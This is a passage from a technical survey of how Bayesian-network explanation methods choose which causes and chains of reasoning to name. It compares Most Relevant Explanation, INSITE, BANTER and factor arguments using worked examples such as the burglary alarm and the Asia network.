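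Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, describes a pattern relevant to the alarm and the smoke. When an effect needs two causes together, people tend to name the less common one, which is why they blame lightning and not dry leaves for a forest fire. When either cause would have been enough and both were present, they tend to name the more common one. Their choice can therefore carry some information about how the causes combine. A program that names the earthquake merely because someone has entered it as a finding does not follow this pattern, and a listener used to human explanations may read too much into its choice.

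Short explanations also have a practical defence. Sember and Zukerman note that covering every hypothesis would make explanations considerably longer, and so unsuitable for a network in which a user has to consider several variables. They add that their short explanations seemed to satisfy users with varied knowledge of probability.

These defences work quite well for "The earthquake set off the alarm." They are much weaker for "so a burglary is less likely", which is a claim about how the model's probability changed. In the smoke example the matching claim is false, and being free to choose which causes to mention can't make it true. Even the part about the event can be true and still be an unsatisfactory explanation. Lewis lists several ways this can happen. The explanation may leave open too many possibilities, concern a part of the history that the listener didn't ask about, or fail to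 correct a mistake that the listener already held.

One such mistake is the fallacy of the single cause, the inference that because one thing caused an effect, nothing else did. If the program names the earthquake and the listener concludes that the alarm had no other cause, the listener has committed the fallacy, not the program. But a designer who can foresee this inference and block it with a few more words has little excuse for not doing so, especially if we judge an explanation by what a listener can do with it, as *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) does.

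### When causes explain only together

Philosophers have lately paid more attention to causes that explain an effect jointly. *Causal selection in context* (2025), which concerns genetics, argues that the interdependence of causes limits the usual philosophical strategies for understanding how scientists select among them. Schupbach, in *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*, asks when someone who wants the best explanation should accept two hypotheses together instead of choosing between them. One of Schupbach's examples is Parkinson's disease. More than 90 percent of cases do not come from a single gene, and most seem to result from interactions among genes or between genes and the environment. A doctor who had to choose between pesticide exposure and a genetic variant would often leave out part of the explanation.

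Adding a hypothesis makes an explanation more informative but also less likely to be true. Schupbach balances the two with a measure of how well a hypothesis *h* explains an effect *e*:

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)\,\sqrt{P(h)}}{P(e)}$$

Without the factor √*P*(*h*), the measure would favour any addition that made the effect even slightly more probable. With *P*(*h*) in place of its square root, it would equal the logarithm of the posterior and would never favour an addition. For two independent causes, adding *B* to *A* improves the score when

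$$\frac{P(e\mid A,B)}{P(e\mid A)}>\frac{1}{\sqrt{P(B)}}$$

A second cause with a prior of 0.10 improves the explanation only if it multiplies the probability of the effect by more than 3.2. Adding a burglary to the earthquake raises the probability of the alarm only from 0.816 to 0.96, a factor of 1.2, so the earthquake alone is the better explanation. Adding an ignition source to the flammable material raises the probability of smoke from 0.18 to 0.9, a factor of 5, so the two causes together are the better explanation.

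Schupbach acknowledges that intermediate weights other than the square root are possible. Here, raising *P*(*h*) to any power between 0.08 and 0.69 gives the same results. A more serious limitation is that the measure ranks explanations of an event, such as the smoke, but does not show whether an explanation correctly describes how the model's probabilities changed.

The measure also allows explanations that name no particular cause. For someone who has heard only the alarm, "an earthquake or a burglary" scores higher than either one alone. For someone who sees only that the landing light is on, "the switches are in opposite positions" scores higher than any statement about one switch. That explanation would let a listener predict correctly what happens when someone moves either switch, and it is as short as "the upstairs switch is up", so the problem with the one-cause explanation of the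 light was not its length.

### Details and reversals

An omission matters most when it would make a listener predict a change in the wrong direction, such as a rise where the model gives a fall. The program has then left out something the listener needed to use the explanation at all. If the listener would still get the direction right, the program has left out a detail, though it may be large enough to be worth quantifying.

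The same omission can be of either kind, depending on the numbers. Sember and Zukerman's main example has three competing hypotheses, *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub>. A new finding raises the causal support for *b*<sub>1</sub> (the support it receives from its parents) by 10 percent. Belief in *b*<sub>1</sub> falls from 45 percent to 43, although a user would expect it to rise. The program explains that support for *b*<sub>2</sub> grew by over 20 percent, and that with *b*<sub>3</sub> practically ruled out by the evidence, the other two compete. Here *b*<sub>3</sub> is a detail, since belief in *b*<sub>1</sub> still falls from 45 percent to 43 when *b*<sub>3</sub> is removed from the calculation.

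Sember and Zukerman then change the evidence so that *b*<sub>3</sub> remains plausible. Without *b*<sub>3</sub>, belief in *b*<sub>1</sub> would fall from 19 percent to 18, but in the full model it stays at 16, because belief in *b*<sub>3</sub> falls about as much as belief in *b*<sub>2</sub> rises. An explanation that mentioned only *b*<sub>2</sub> would wrongly imply that belief in *b*<sub>1</sub> falls, so their program adds *b*<sub>3</sub> back to the explanation. With more than three hypotheses, the program might still miss some interactions, and they called for extensive testing to find out how much these matter.

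An omission can also be safe for the present findings but not for others. In the film example, Yap and colleagues suppose that a friend makes no difference once a person has both time and money. Their method then leaves the friend out of that person's explanation, and nothing is lost. If the person ran out of money, a friend who might pay for the ticket could matter again. A program can take this into account if it has information about which findings are likely to change, but the current posterior alone does not provide that information.

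*Interactive causes and causal selection* (Frühstückl, 2025) gives examples of different ways an explanation can mislead by leaving out a condition. Frühstückl defines a causal interaction as a case in which the effect of one factor on another depends on a third. Some conditions merely enable a cause to work. A drug may help only patients with a certain genetic variant, so a patient without the variant who hears "the drug brought about the recovery" will expect a benefit and get none. Other conditions change what the cause does. In one of Frühstückl's examples, a fertiliser helps plants in slightly acidic soil but harms them in strongly acidic or alkaline soil. A gardener with alkaline soil who hears "the plants grew because of the fertiliser" may use it and harm their own plants. Frühstückl objects to calling both kinds of factor background conditions, because that label hides the difference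 between them.

A few extra words are often enough to prevent such a mistake. Mill describes a man who takes mercury, goes outdoors and catches cold. People might say the air caused the cold, but the mercury may have been necessary too, so Mill gives the cause more accurately as "exposure to the air while under the effect of mercury". This is still short, and it no longer implies that the air would have given a cold to someone who had not taken mercury.

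## How programs choose which causes to name

Mill could name the mercury because he already knew that it mattered, but a program has to work out from its tables which causes matter. Most methods explain an observation by choosing values for unobserved variables, so they explain the event rather than the model's conclusion about it. Whether the explanation includes a second cause depends on which combinations a method considers and how it scores them.

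### The most probable explanation

Programs usually choose the most probable combination of values for all the unobserved variables, which Pearl called the most probable explanation. Because it includes a value for each of these variables, it gets longer as their number grows. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* applies this method to the Asia network, a standard teaching example about a patient with chest trouble. If the patient is short of breath, the most probable explanation is that the patient smokes and has bronchitis, but it also includes values for whether the patient has visited Asia and for the X-ray result.

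A second cause always gets a value, though often the value is "absent". In the alarm example with priors of 0.10, an earthquake without a burglary and a burglary without an earthquake each have a probability of 47 percent, and both together have 6 percent. In the smoke example, the most probable explanation is neither flammable material nor an ignition source, at 37.5 percent, while the other three combinations have 21 percent each. This explanation doesn't account for the smoke, and the chance that at least one of the causes is present is 62.5 percent.

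Continuous variables allow more extreme cases. In an example from *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026), the probability density peaks at 9, so 9 is the most probable value, but the region around that peak holds only about 0.1 percent of the total probability.

The answer can also change when the model becomes more detailed. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (Chajewska and Halpern, 2013) retells an example of Pearl's in which a patient with some symptom is healthy with probability 0.8 and has a fatal disease with probability 0.2. Adding a variable for which of eight equally likely holidays the patient will take if healthy splits good health into eight cases with probability 0.1 each. The most probable explanation then becomes the fatal disease, although nobody has learned anything about the patient's health.

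A designer can shorten the answer by choosing which variables it should cover and having the program sum over the rest. This variant is usually called MAP, for maximum a posteriori. Kwisthout (2022), in *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, proposes testing whether observing one of the omitted variables could change the answer. The alarm example fails this test. A program asked only about burglary would answer that one occurred, with a probability of 53 percent, but confirming the earthquake would lower that probability to 12 percent and reverse the answer.

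A program has to test the omitted variables in combination as well as one at a time, because some can change the result only together. In one of Kwisthout's examples, observing either of two omitted variables alone keeps the target's probability below 50 percent, whatever the observed value, but one combination of their values raises it to 60 percent. Checking every combination is intractable in general. The problem may be smaller in practice, because only a small proportion of the omitted variables usually matter, according to *Speeding up approximate MAP by applying domain knowledge about relevant variables* (2024).

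### Scores that favour short or long answers

If a program can leave variables out of an explanation, such as by naming "an earthquake" without mentioning burglary, no combination it considers can be more probable than the best statement about a single variable, because adding a condition never makes a statement more probable. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, illustrate this with a circuit of four gates, A, B, C and D. A defective gate lets current through. Current can cross the circuit if A is defective, or if B is defective together with C or D. Once someone observes current, the most probable single fault is B, at 65 percent, although a defect in B alone would not let current across. The most probable single statement of any kind is that D works properly, at 70 percent.

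Scoring a combination of causes by how probable it makes the observation has the opposite fault. An earthquake and a burglary together make the alarm more probable than an earthquake alone, so the program would name both, even if the burglary added very little. For the circuit, the program would report that all four gates are defective.

### Most Relevant Explanation

Yuan and colleagues wanted a score that does not favour either extreme. Their method, Most Relevant Explanation, considers every combination of values for any one or more of the target variables (here, the possible causes). It picks the combination *x* with the highest generalised Bayes factor for the evidence *e*:

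$$GBF(x;e)=\frac{P(e\mid x)}{P(e\mid \text{not }x)}$$

"Not *x*" covers every alternative to *x*. The factor also equals the posterior odds of *x* divided by its prior odds, so it measures how much the evidence has raised the odds of the explanation. A high prior probability does not by itself increase the factor.

The alarm sounds with probability 0.816 if there is an earthquake and 0.08 if there is not, so the earthquake's factor is 10.2. The table gives the other results, where *A* is the earthquake or the flammable material and *B* is the burglary or the ignition source.

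| Explanation | Alarm: posterior | Alarm: factor | Smoke: posterior | Smoke: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* present, *B* not mentioned | 53% | 10.2 | 42% | 6.4 |
| *A* present, *B* absent | 47% | 8.9 | 21% | 2.7 |
| Both present | 6% | 6.6 | 21% | 26 |
| Neither present | 0% | 0 | 37.5% | 0.14 |

The method names one cause for the alarm and both for the smoke, as Schupbach's measure did. (*B* alone scores the same as *A* alone, because the two causes have the same figures.)

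Whether a second cause *y* is worth adding to *x* depends on the conditional Bayes factor, which compares the evidence with and without *y* when *x* is already present. Yuan and colleagues prove that adding *y* raises the score only if

$$\frac{P(e\mid x,y)}{P(e\mid x,\text{not }y)}>\frac{P(\text{not }x)}{P(\text{not }x\mid e)}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold, the factor by which the evidence has reduced the probability that *x* is absent. A second cause has to contribute more when the evidence supports the first more strongly. For the alarm, the left side is 0.96/0.8, or 1.2, and the threshold is 1.92, so the program omits the burglary. For the smoke, the left side is 9 and the threshold is 1.54, so it names the ignition source.

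The program could have named both causes of the alarm, but it named only one because of the table in its model. A program whose format allows only one cause would give the same answer for the alarm, but it would also name only one cause for the smoke. A user who sees only the sentence about the alarm cannot tell which program wrote it.

If a program listed several explanations by score alone, the list would be repetitive, since the top four for the circuit all include defects in B and C. *Most Relevant Explanation* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) therefore drops an explanation if part of it scores at least as well by itself, or if a longer explanation that contains it scores higher. For the circuit, this leaves B and C together (42.6), A alone (39.4), and B and D together (35.9). For the alarm, it would leave "an earthquake" and "a burglary" as separate explanations, and for the smoke, only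 the two causes together.

### What the score does not settle

The method can name two causes together even when confirming one makes the other less likely, an effect called explaining away. This happens in the version of the smoke example where the two causes together produce smoke with probability 0.4. The two together score 11.6 and either one alone scores 4.6, so the method names both. Yuan and colleagues prove that explaining away occurs when the conditional factor of the second cause is lower than its ordinary factor, and here the factors are 4 and 4.6. The program could compare these two factors to tell whether confirming one cause makes the other more or less likely, but it decides which causes to name by comparing 4 with a different threshold, 1.36.

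The number of causes named can also depend on how finely the model divides them. Yuan and colleagues consider a Mr. Smith, who dies after a holiday. If he is in poor health, hiking gives him a 90 percent chance of dying and staying at home a 10 percent chance. When the network has a single value for hiking, the method names both poor health and hiking, with a factor of 36. When it has a separate value for each of 100 identical trails, the method names only poor health, with a factor of 26, because each trail is improbable. Yuan and colleagues think it reasonable to omit the trail as an unimportant detail. But the shorter explanation also leaves out the hiking itself, so someone in poor health would not learn from it to stay at home.

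Most Relevant Explanation also has difficulty with the householder's own question, in which the earthquake is already a finding. The method treats all findings as things to explain and looks for causes only among the other variables. With the alarm and the earthquake both entered, the only candidates are "a burglary", with a factor of 1.2, and "no burglary", with 0.83. The method would name a burglary, which has a probability of 12 percent. A program could suppress this answer by using a scale that Yuan and colleagues suggest, on which factors between 1 and 3 are "barely worth mentioning", but it still could not name the earthquake.

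Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff (2012), in *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks*, avoid this by separating the finding that needs explaining from the others. If someone asks why the grass is wet and already knows that it has been raining, the rain can be the explanation and does not itself need explaining. They also require the explanation to be a cause, and measure its influence by what would happen if someone set that variable to a given value. Wetting the grass would not make it rain, so wet grass can never explain rain.

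The causal explanation tree method adds one variable at a time, picking the one with the most causal influence on the observation given the values already chosen. It stops when no remaining variable has enough influence. With the stopping threshold that Yuan and colleagues used in their tests, it would stop after the earthquake in the alarm example, but it would add the ignition source after the flammable material.

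Adding variables one at a time is quick, but it can miss causes that matter only in combination. The tree would never get its first variable in the landing light example, because neither switch matters on its own. Most Relevant Explanation compares whole combinations and gives a factor of about 2.5 to each arrangement with the switches in opposite positions. But it cannot report "the switches are in opposite positions" as one explanation, because Yuan and colleagues exclude explanations containing "or". They argue that there would be too many to consider and no clear way to choose among them.

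### Comparing causal stories

The scenario method of Henrion and Druzdzel comes closer to explaining the conclusion. The program lists the likeliest stories in which the target is true and the likeliest in which it is false, then adds up the probabilities in each list to get the target's probability. It presents each story in causal order and uses "but" to mark a surprising event, as in "a cat but no allergy". It then compares the main stories, mentioning only events whose probabilities differ by a factor of more than 1.2.

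Cut-offs keep the explanation short. Under one of them, a story gets its own line only if it supplies more than 10 percent of the probability that the target is true, or of the probability that it is false. The story in which Harry has both a cold and an allergy had no line of its own after the sneezing. It gets one after the paw prints and the bark, because its probability is then 5 percent, which is more than a tenth of the 44 percent probability of a cold.

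In the alarm example, the story with both an earthquake and a burglary supplies just under 12 percent of the probability of a burglary, so a 10 percent cut-off would keep it and a 12 percent cut-off would remove it. In the smoke example, the story with both causes supplies half the probability of an ignition source, and no sensible cut-off would remove it. The model therefore affects which stories are shown, but in close cases the designer's choice of cut-off decides whether the reader sees the second cause. Users can change the cut-offs, but they have little reason to if they have never seen the missing story.

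### Leaving the choice to the user

Chajewska and Halpern object to ranking explanations by posterior probability alone, as Pearl's method and the scenario method do. They also object to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's proposal to rank explanations by how much they raise the probability of the observation. Under that proposal, adding an irrelevant fact to an explanation doesn't lower its rank, and a rare disease ranks as high as a common disease if both produce the observed symptom equally often.

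One example shows how much the two rankings can differ. A bag holds 99 coins that land heads nine times out of ten and one coin that lands tails nine times out of ten. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it, and gets tails. The coin is still 92 percent likely to be one of those biased towards heads, but that hardly explains the tails. The coin biased towards tails would explain the result well, but it was very unlikely to be drawn.

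Chajewska and Halpern judge each explanation by two numbers, its prior probability and its explanatory power, which is the factor by which it raises the probability of the observation. One explanation is better than another only if it is at least as good on both. Multiplying the two numbers would just give the explanation's posterior probability.

| Explanation | Prior | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|
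| Alarm: earthquake | 0.10 | 5.3 |
| Alarm: earthquake and burglary | 0.01 | 6.3 |
| Smoke: flammable material | 0.10 | 4.2 |
| Smoke: material and ignition source | 0.01 | 20.8 |

This rule doesn't choose between one cause and two in either example. The longer explanation always has the lower prior and the higher power, so the program would show both and let the user decide. Showing both is reasonable for the smoke, but for the alarm the burglary adds so little that most users would probably rather not see it. Chajewska and Halpern concede that their ordering seems too weak.

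Their definition also lets the length of an explanation depend on the listener. An explanation can include facts and a description of the causal mechanism, and the program may leave out whatever the listener already knows. In an example they take from Gärdenfors, Mr. Johansson has lung cancer. A close friend who knows that he worked with asbestos needs to hear only that asbestos causes cancer, while a doctor needs to hear only about his job. By this standard, "The earthquake set off the alarm" is complete only for a householder who already knows how the alarm responds to earthquakes. Chajewska and Halpern assume for simplicity that the user knows what the system knows, though they call this unrealistic.

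Like Tešić and Wick, they treat explaining a belief and explaining a fact as separate tasks. To explain a belief, such as that it rained last night, they would trace the reasons back to an observation, such as wet grass, using methods that describe paths of evidence through the network.

### Which methods match people's choices

Researchers had mostly defended these methods by appealing to their own intuitions about particular examples. In *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013) tested the methods against other people's judgments. They included the most probable explanation, Most Relevant Explanation, the causal explanation tree, and an older explanation tree that picks variables by how much they reveal about one another and ranks the resulting explanations by posterior probability.

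The study used two networks. The first was a version of the circuit, presented as a story about alien diseases or lake ecology. In the disease story, a fever requires two proteins. Disease A produces both, disease B produces one, and diseases C and D each produce the other. In the second network, a genetic risk factor and a vaccine affect whether an alien falls ill. Participants saw how common each cause was and how it worked, and could look back at this while answering.

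In the first experiment, 109 people wrote the single best explanation of the fever or illness, which could include more than one cause. In the second, 165 people rated explanations from very bad to very good. The table shows each method's rank correlation with the written explanations, then its agreement with the ratings. Perfect agreement with the ratings would score 7 for the circuit and 3.5 for the vaccine network. The last row gives the average for a random ordering without ties.

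| Method | Written: circuit | Written: vaccine | Rated: circuit | Rated: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation tree | 0.22 | 0.93 | 5.60 | 3.00 |
| Most Relevant Explanation | 0.20 | 0.83 | 5.43 | 2.96 |
| Most probable explanation | −0.06 | 0.32 | 5.26 | 2.64 |
| Older explanation tree | 0.08 | 0.17 | 4.99 | 2.55 |
| Random ordering | 0 | 0 | 4.85 | 2.53 |

The causal explanation tree and Most Relevant Explanation fitted best throughout, but the fit was strong only for the written explanations in the vaccine network. For the circuit, both correlations were weak and just missed statistical significance. In the ratings, even the best method scored less than halfway between a random ordering and a perfect match. The older tree did barely better than chance.

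The figures for the causal explanation tree come from applying its scoring rule to every explanation. When Pacer and colleagues counted only the explanations that the tree would build, its correlation for the circuit fell to 0.06. The two most popular answers were "A" and "B and C", but a tree that starts with A cannot contain "B and C". The scoring rule also left 38 explanations tied for first place, because any sufficient set of causes always produces the effect in this version of the circuit.

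People sometimes preferred two causes to one. In the vaccine network, 73 percent named both the risk factor and the missing vaccination. In the circuit, 43 percent named B and C, and 40 percent named A alone. Pacer and colleagues found the 43 percent surprising, because B and C together were less probable and more complex than A, and earlier research had found that people like simple explanations. Because neither answer had a majority, a program that gives only one explanation of the circuit will disagree with more than half its users, whichever it chooses. These participants could also see the whole causal mechanism, unlike a householder who hears one sentence about an earthquake.

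## How programs choose which chains of reasoning to describe

To explain why it puts the probability of a burglary at 12 percent, a program has to choose which findings to mention and which paths through the network to describe, because naming the causes of an alarm doesn't explain the number. It can leave out an interaction between causes when making either choice.

### Removing findings or entering them alone

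Suermondt developed INSITE, the subject of a 1992 Stanford doctoral thesis, for people surprised by a network's conclusion. In *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, Suermondt and Cooper list some likely reasons for the surprise. There may be too many findings for anyone to judge their combined effect, or the findings may conflict. The user may not know how the findings relate to the target, or may disagree with whoever built the network.

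INSITE measures the influence of a finding by removing it and recomputing the target's probabilities. Lacave and Díez report that Suermondt considered several ways of measuring the resulting difference and settled on cross-entropy. For a finding *f* among all the findings *e*, and a target with values *d*, the cost of omitting *f* is

$$\sum_d P(d\mid e)\,\log\frac{P(d\mid e)}{P(d\mid e\text{ without }f)}$$

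The cost is zero if removing the finding changes nothing. INSITE also shows whether each finding contributes to or conflicts with the overall change in the target's probability.

In the alarm example with priors of 0.10, the alarm and the earthquake together raise the probability of a burglary from 10 percent to 12. The alarm alone would raise it to 53 percent, and the earthquake alone would leave it at 10. INSITE would score the effect of omitting the earthquake at 0.38 and of omitting the alarm at only 0.002. It would therefore pick out the earthquake as by far the more influential finding, and mark it as conflicting with the small overall rise. It would give the alarm almost no influence, although the earthquake affects the probability of a burglary only if the alarm has sounded.

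Haddawy, Jacobson and Kahn (1997), in *BANTER*, adapted INSITE into a program for teaching medical diagnosis, and reversed the test. BANTER clears all the findings and enters each one alone. It then calculates

$$\text{influence of }f=\sum_d \log\frac{P(d\mid e)}{P(d)}\,\log\frac{P(d\mid f)}{P(d)}$$

For a yes-or-no target, this is positive when the finding alone moves the probability in the same direction as all the findings together. A finding that moves it further than they do still counts as agreeing. Haddawy and colleagues reason that other evidence must then have pulled the probability back.

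One of their examples is a 41-year-old woman with abdominal pain. BANTER gives the probability of gallstones as 12.8 percent before any evidence. Guarding (tensed abdominal muscles) alone would raise it to 17.5 percent, her age alone to 17.2 percent, and all the findings together raise it to 22.7 percent. Treating guarding and age separately loses little here. Multiplying the prior odds by their separate effects gives 23.1 percent, so the two findings barely interact and the others almost cancel out.

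The same format would fail badly for the burglary. BANTER would report a prior of 10 percent, a probability of 53 percent from the alarm alone, and a final probability of 12 percent. An earthquake by itself leaves the probability of a burglary at 10 percent, so its influence is zero and BANTER would not list it. The reader would see a large drop with no reason for it, whereas the householder's one-cause explanation at least names the earthquake.

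Haddawy and colleagues describe INSITE as looking for necessary evidence and BANTER as looking for sufficient evidence. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 10 percent, either of two test results alone raises it to 80 percent, and both together raise it to 81 percent. INSITE would count neither result as important, because removing one changes almost nothing, while BANTER would list both. Now suppose one finding alone leaves the probability at 10 percent, another alone raises it to 20 percent, and the two together lower it to 1 percent. BANTER would miss the finding that has no effect alone, but INSITE would include it. They note that explaining away can produce this pattern.

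For the landing light, where neither switch position matters alone, BANTER would list no important findings. INSITE would list both, but would not show that each matters only in combination with the other. Suermondt considered testing every subset of the findings to detect such groups, but this can be too slow when there are many subsets.

### Paths that look separate

Once it has chosen the findings, BANTER looks for the paths by which each could affect the target. It ignores paths above a certain length and shows at most five for each finding, favouring the strongest and then the shortest. To calculate a path's strength, the program measures how much the finding changes the probabilities of each variable along the path, and takes the smallest change. Each chosen path becomes a line of text such as "GUARDING is caused by CHOLECYSTITIS, which is caused by GALLSTONES."

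Haddawy and colleagues point out that this can mislead. Suppose a finding makes two intermediate events, *B* and *C*, more likely, and both lead to *D*, which leads to the target. Describing the paths through *B* and *C* on separate lines is appropriate if either event can bring about *D*, but if *D* requires both, it wrongly implies that either would have been enough. BANTER prints the same two lines in both cases. The smoke example has this problem at the edge of a small network, where a reader might notice it, but it can also occur deep inside a large one.

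The program can also produce inconsistent results. It measures a finding's influence with all other findings removed, but searches for paths with all of them in place. It may therefore rate a finding as influential and then find no path from it to the target, because another finding blocks the way. Haddawy and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the observable variables in most networks are on the periphery.

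INSITE handles conflict between chains better, by highlighting those that agree with the overall result and shading those that oppose it. But according to Lacave and Díez, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the numbers of variables and arrows.

Druzdzel and Henrion avoided most of the arithmetic by keeping only the sign of each influence (positive, negative, zero or unknown). Their program follows these signs from a finding to the target and turns each step into a sentence. Lacave and Díez give a pattern for two causes of an observed effect, in which *A* and *B* may each cause *C*, but *A* explains *C* and so there is no evidence for *B*. If *A* is an earthquake and *B* is a burglary, this is very close to the householder's sentence, so a program should use the pattern only where the product synergy is negative.

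Signs alone are not enough when influences oppose each other. The alarm makes a burglary more likely and the earthquake makes it less likely, so the combined sign is "unknown". A program that used only signs could not tell the householder whether the two findings together made a burglary more or less likely.

### Scoring tables

In *Trying to approximate Statistical Models as Scoring Tables*, Sevilla calls the weakest-link measure "somewhat ad-hoc" and tries giving each path a score that can be added to the others. The scores are log-odds (natural logarithms of the odds), so adding them multiplies the odds.

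To build the table, the program lists every path from a possible finding to the target, along with the observations that would let evidence flow along it. It scores each path by estimating how much the finding would shift the target's log-odds through that path alone. When someone enters findings, the program starts with the target's initial log-odds and adds the scores of all the paths that apply. A user could in principle do this by hand from a printed table.

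Sevilla tried this on the Asia network, the teaching example about a patient with chest trouble. Across all possible combinations of findings, the median difference from the exact answer was 0.15 log-odds, enough to move a probability from 50 to 54 percent. On CHILD, a larger network, the results were off by about 0.5 log-odds, enough to move a probability from 50 to 62 percent. Sevilla suspected a systematic error but did not know how to find it.

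The tables also could not handle noisy-OR. If the alarm has a third possible cause, such as a passing lorry, with the same prior of 0.10 and strength of 0.8 as the others, the probability of a burglary after the alarm is 38 percent. Confirming either the earthquake or the lorry lowers it to 12 percent, a fall of about 1.5 log-odds. If someone confirms both, a scoring table subtracts 1.5 twice and arrives at 3 percent. The correct answer is 10 percent, because once the earthquake has accounted for the alarm, confirming the lorry barely lowers the probability of a burglary any further. This error would occur even if the scores for the separate paths were perfectly accurate.

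### Factor arguments

*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) replaced the table with a method that checks whether two lines of evidence interact before describing them separately. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) developed this method further.

The method first converts the network into a factor graph. A factor assigns a number to each combination of values of one or more variables. A probability table is a factor, and so is a finding, which assigns 1 to the observed value and 0 to the others. Every table becomes its own node in the graph, joined to each variable in it. A factor argument is a loop-free part of this graph that leads from one or more findings to the target. Each table in the argument is one step of inference.

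Each step starts from updates about some of the variables in the table, called its premises, and produces an update about another variable, *Y*. If *φ* is the table and *δ*<sub>1</sub> to *δ*<sub>n</sub> are the premises, the step effect is

$$\delta_Y=\frac{\sum \phi\,\delta_1\cdots\delta_n}{\sum \phi}$$

Both sums run over every variable in the table except *Y*. The formula gives one number for each value of *Y*, and only the ratio between these numbers matters. The numerator resembles message passing. Dividing by the denominator removes what the table would imply about *Y* without any premises. Sevilla and colleagues describe the formula as purely heuristic.

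To find the effect of a whole argument, the program works forward from the findings and uses the result of each step as a premise of the next. When several steps lead to the same variable, it multiplies their effects. The argument's strength in favour of a value *t* of the target is then

$$\log\frac{\delta_T(t)}{\text{average of }\delta_T\text{ over the other values}}$$

A positive strength favours *t* and a negative one counts against it. For a yes-or-no target, a strength of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

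Two arguments are independent if multiplying their separate effects gives their combined effect. The program can then describe each one separately without losing anything. Sevilla and colleagues give an example where independence fails, using a variable *C* that is true if *A* and *B* are both true and false otherwise. By the formula, *A* alone favours *C* by 3 to 1, and so does *B*. Multiplying these gives 9 to 1, but *C* is certain when *A* and *B* are both true, so the program has to present the two arguments together.

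Almost no arguments in a real network would be exactly independent, so the program allows a small gap between their joint effect and the product of their separate effects. It measures this gap in log-odds and separates the arguments only if the gap is below a threshold. In the Asia network, for example, bronchitis affects the probability of shortness of breath both directly and through smoking and lung cancer. Sevilla found these two arguments independent to within 0.03, so a program can explain them one at a time. Attribution scores, which rank the findings by influence, would not show which path matters more.

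The program lists every path from a finding to the target and tries combining these paths. It keeps a combination as one argument if no way of splitting it comes within the threshold. It then drops any argument contained in a larger one and sorts the rest by strength.

### The abnormal X-ray

Suppose a patient has an abnormal chest X-ray but does not have tuberculosis, and the doctor wants to know whether the patient has lung cancer. The Asia network has an intermediate variable, "tuberculosis or cancer", which is true if the patient has either disease. An X-ray is abnormal with probability 0.98 if this variable is true and 0.05 if it is false.

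The first step goes from the X-ray to the intermediate variable, with an effect of 0.98 to 0.05, or 19.6 to 1. The premises of the second step are this update and the absence of tuberculosis. Without tuberculosis, the intermediate variable is true exactly when the patient has lung cancer, so the whole effect carries over to lung cancer. The argument's strength is log 19.6, or 2.98.

The two findings have much weaker effects separately. The absence of tuberculosis alone does not change the odds of lung cancer, so its effect is 1 to 1. The formula gives only 1.9 to 1 for the X-ray alone. The product of the separate effects is therefore 1.9, while the joint effect is 19.6, a difference of 2.3 in log-odds. This difference is far above the threshold of 0.5 that Sevilla uses in several examples, so the program has to present the findings together.

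Templates turn the argument into English. The direct version states the two findings, then says that the X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" strongly more likely, and that this and the absence of tuberculosis make lung cancer strongly more likely. "Strongly" means a strength between 1 and 10. The terms for lower strengths are "moderately", "weakly" and, below 0.1, "tenuously". A contrastive version says that a patient with one of the two diseases usually has lung cancer, and that the absence of tuberculosis makes this more certain. A one-sentence overview goes directly from the findings to lung cancer, without the intermediate step.

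The overview overstates the certainty of the diagnosis. Strength measures how much the findings would favour lung cancer if the starting odds were even, but the prior probability of lung cancer in this network is only 5.5 percent. The two findings raise that probability to 53 percent, so a patient told "we infer lung cancer" would still have a 47 percent chance of not having it.

The test of independence is also less reliable than this example suggests. For the X-ray alone, the formula adds up the rows of the table with and without tuberculosis as if both were equally likely, but about 1 percent of patients in the network have tuberculosis. With the network's probabilities, the X-ray alone multiplies the odds of lung cancer by 16, not 1.9, and raises its probability to 49 percent. The absence of tuberculosis adds only four percentage points. The real gap is about 0.2 log-odds, below the threshold.

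Presenting the findings together does no harm here, but the formula greatly exaggerates how much they interact. The interaction would be strong if the patient had tuberculosis, because tuberculosis would account for the X-ray and the probability of lung cancer would fall from 49 percent back to 5.5 percent.

### How closely the arguments match the posterior

If a set of arguments covers the important evidence and describes its interactions correctly, multiplying the prior odds by the effects of the arguments should give roughly the true posterior. Sevilla tested this with 200 random queries on each of two networks. One of them, ALARM, has 37 variables and is used for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. Sevilla compared the results with answers from message passing, which is exact in networks without loops and approximate in others. The baseline was the error from ignoring the findings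 and always answering with the prior.

| Network and measure | Arguments | Prior only |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, median error in log-odds | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Asia, mean error in probability | 7.8 points | 17.2 points |
| ALARM, median error in log-odds | 1.63 | 1.62 |
| ALARM, mean error in probability | 8.6 points | 22.4 points |

The arguments had scarcely less typical error in log-odds than the prior, which ignores the findings, but they were much better at avoiding large errors in probability. On the Asia network, the worst 5 percent of errors were at least 28 percentage points for the arguments and at least 87 for the prior. Sevilla concluded that the method was "qualitatively right", though not a perfect approximation, and found the results for the ALARM network less clear-cut.

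Sevilla and colleagues later tested seven networks with between 5 and 37 variables. The mean error in probability ranged from 7 to 14 percentage points. The rank correlation between the approximate and correct probabilities was at least 0.92, which they took as evidence that the explanations focus on the right parts of the reasoning.

That correlation is only limited evidence that the approximation is accurate. The approximation starts from the correct prior, and priors vary widely among randomly chosen targets, so even a program that ignored the findings might rank many queries correctly. The average error of 7 to 14 points is also larger than some of the changes an explanation has to describe. For example, the earthquake and the alarm together change the probability of a burglary by only two points.

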